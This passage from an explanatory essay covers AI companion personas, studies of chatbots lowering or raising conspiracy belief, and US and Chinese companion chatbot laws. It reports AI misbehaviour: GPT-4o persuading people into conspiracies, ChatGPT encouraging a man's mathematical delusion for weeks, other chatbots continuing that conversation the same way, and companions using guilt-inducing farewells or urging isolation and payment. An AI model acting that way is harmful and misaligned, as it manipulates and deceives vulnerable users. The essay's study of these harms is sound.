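New York and California have instead tried to stop children from building up a history with a chatbot. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) forbids a chatbot to use personal or health information that a minor gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. California will switch off memory between conversations by default. Limits like these could help, since Anna refused the demanding rule when she had no history with the persona. But a chatbot may give worse help to a teenager with an eating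 disorder if it has no record of the disorder the next day. The benefit is also uncertain, because four weeks of memory didn't increase how much people liked the AI in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

### Talking people out of a belief

An AI can also help someone doubt what a group or another AI has told him. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. Each then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which typically took about eight minutes. The AI argued against the theory with some of them and discussed something unrelated with the rest. Among those who discussed the theory, belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. About a quarter of the believers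 in this group no longer thought the theory was more likely true than not. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and found one misleading and none false.

Follow-up work by overlapping teams suggests that the facts persuaded people. The effect was about as large when people thought they were talking to a human expert, and it largely disappeared when the researchers told the AI to argue without facts or evidence.

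AI that can talk people out of conspiracy theories can also talk them into believing them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against theories that 2,724 people were unsure about. A version without safeguards raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version raised belief almost as much. People rated the AI that promoted conspiracies more highly than the one that argued against them. A second, corrective conversation undid the new beliefs, and instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at creating them.

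Such dialogues challenge the belief that connects a benefit to a demand, not the benefit itself. They should work best on claims that evidence can settle, such as a new theory of physics, and worst on promises that nobody can check, such as awakening or salvation. They also leave a member's friendships unchanged, so someone who changes his mind still has to face his fellow believers. The experiments included only people who had agreed to take part.

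Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto, spent three weeks in 2025 believing, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the internet's security. According to The New York Times, he then described it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero, and he stopped believing it. But when the newspaper gave Gemini and Claude parts of the original conversation to continue, both responded much as ChatGPT had. Starting a fresh conversation seems to have helped Brooks more than switching to another company's chatbot.

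A chatbot might also ease the loss itself. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which people who had one session with a chatbot that questioned their beliefs about a breakup were less distressed a week later than people who only filled in questionnaires. The advantage had shrunk by one month. The breakups were between people, and an advantage is easy to show against a control group that got no attention, but few other experiments have tried to reduce anything like Anna's 10.

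### Help from people who have been through it

Brooks now helps run support meetings for the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Etienne Brisson founded it after a relative's breakdown. A member who has lost a persona, and with it the belief that she was chosen for something, meets people who don't need the story explained. This replaces some of the company and recognition she has lost, which makes leaving easier, and the group asks very little in return.

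No study has compared users who join such a group with similar users who don't. The nearest good evidence comes from Alcoholics Anonymous. A 2020 Cochrane review of 27 studies found that 42% of people in programmes that encouraged them to join AA were completely abstinent a year later, compared with 35% of those who received other treatments. The review shows only that mutual support can help people give something up. Former users of a persona have no physical addiction, and the programmes studied were much more structured than an online meeting.

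### What companion chatbot laws require

Twelve American states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026. Three of these laws are in force and nine take effect in 2027, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The table covers New York and California, with China for comparison.

| Law | In force from | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
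| New York, 2025 | November 2025 | For users of any age, a notice at the start and every three hours that this is an AI, and referral in a crisis |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | A suicide and self-harm protocol for everyone, and a break reminder every three hours for known minors |
| China | July 2026 | Detecting distress, intervening in crises, limiting excessive use, users' control of their data |
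| New York, 2026 | January 2027 | A ban on twelve features for minors |
| California, Adam's Law | Mostly July 2027 | For children, risk assessments, time limits, memory off by default and independent audits |

New York's earlier AI companion law carries fines of up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Only the state can enforce that law, whereas California's SB 243 lets injured users sue.

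New York's new law comes closest to banning a harmful commitment. It forbids chatbots to encourage minors to keep their conversations secret, isolate themselves or avoid seeking help from professionals or suitable adults. It also bans flattering minors or suggesting to them that the chatbot is alive, has human emotions or has a personal relationship with them. The law does not stop a companion from urging an adult to isolate himself, as long as the operator has checked his age.

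Some of these terms are vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, said it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). California's Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, is more procedural. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), the law requires operators either to determine every user's age or to protect everyone as if they were children. This closes a gap in SB 243, whose rules for minors applied only when the operator knew the user's age. The June draft of the bill set default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day.

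Other states have begun to regulate how products retain users. Oregon's and Washington's laws, both due in January 2027, cover engagement and design (Gluck 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). Washington's law addresses tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in farewell messages, such as making a minor feel guilty for leaving. China's December 2025 draft went further, requiring emotional companion services to offer users of any age an easy exit (Geopolitechs, *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*). But a law meant to reduce dependence can cause the loss that dependent users fear, as the deletions by Chinese platforms in July 2026 showed.

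Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that age checks and blanket bans failed on social media and will fail for chatbots too, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws — while pushing for loopholes*, reports that AI companies have supported some laws, as OpenAI did with Adam's Law, while trying to get key products exempted from others.

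### A tarot reader, a laptop and a guru

In the autumn of 2024, Luke Whiting and Max Ockner launched a set of AI characters on Instagram, using Anthropic's Claude. Only one caught on, a tarot reader called Iris Winter. Users could send a certain number of messages for free before the bot asked for a few dollars. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down* reports that the founders saw, in the thousands of messages that followed, that some users were close to homelessness, others mentioned self-harm, and a few chatted incessantly. The founders shut the bot down, although no companion chatbot law required them to.

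Today's laws would probably apply to Iris Winter, since neither SB 243 nor New York's 2026 law exempts small operators. Eichen's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* explains that the duty falls on whoever offers the chatbot to the public, whatever model it runs on. Using Claude therefore wouldn't have passed the responsibility to Anthropic. But a state attorney general is more likely to sue OpenAI, as eight states did in October 2026, than two men with an Instagram account.

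The laws barely apply to someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs a persona on his own laptop. He is both operator and user, and New York's definition of a protected user leaves out anyone acting as an operator. The company that published the model isn't providing him with a companion. If he offers the persona to strangers, he takes on the same duties as any other operator. Strict rules for companies could push the most attached users towards private copies, where nobody else can change the persona or notice a crisis.

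SB 243 has no exemption for spiritual apps. It covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, apart from narrow exceptions such as customer service. An AI guru with a long memory fits that description, though a tarot app that doesn't store past readings might not. For an adult follower in California, however, the law requires little beyond the crisis protocol and a notice that the guru is an AI if he could mistake it for a person. It doesn't prohibit messages urging him to give money, obey the guru or break with his family.

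### Protecting users without judging their beliefs

These laws regulate the operator of a persona, and none of them stops its followers from meeting, posting or praying together. They therefore avoid the worst features of deprogramming and of bans on religious dress.

New York's rules for minors could still restrict religious teaching. A Sunday-school app that lets children talk to a saint presents a human character, who is perhaps also an authority figure. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that a neutral law that applies to everyone can generally restrict a religious practice, and New York's law doesn't single out religion. The law may be harder to defend against a free-speech challenge. In 2011 the court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. But in 2025, at an early stage of a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI,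 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

Adults have a stronger claim to choose their own companions and spiritual leaders. For them, the easiest rules to defend are those that could apply to any seller, such as requirements to disclose that the product is a machine, let customers leave without pleading, and give them their data. These rules make leaving easier without requiring officials to decide whether a teaching is true. A ban on telling adults that an AI is conscious would be much harder to defend, because that is the central belief of some groups.

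An adult whose AI guru asks for her savings would have to rely mostly on ordinary fraud law. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), which concerned a family accused of raising money with false claims of healing powers, the Supreme Court held that a jury may not decide whether religious claims are true. A jury could still consider whether the people making the claims believed them. That test would be hard to apply to an AI persona, but a court could ask whether the company collecting the money believed the persona's claims.
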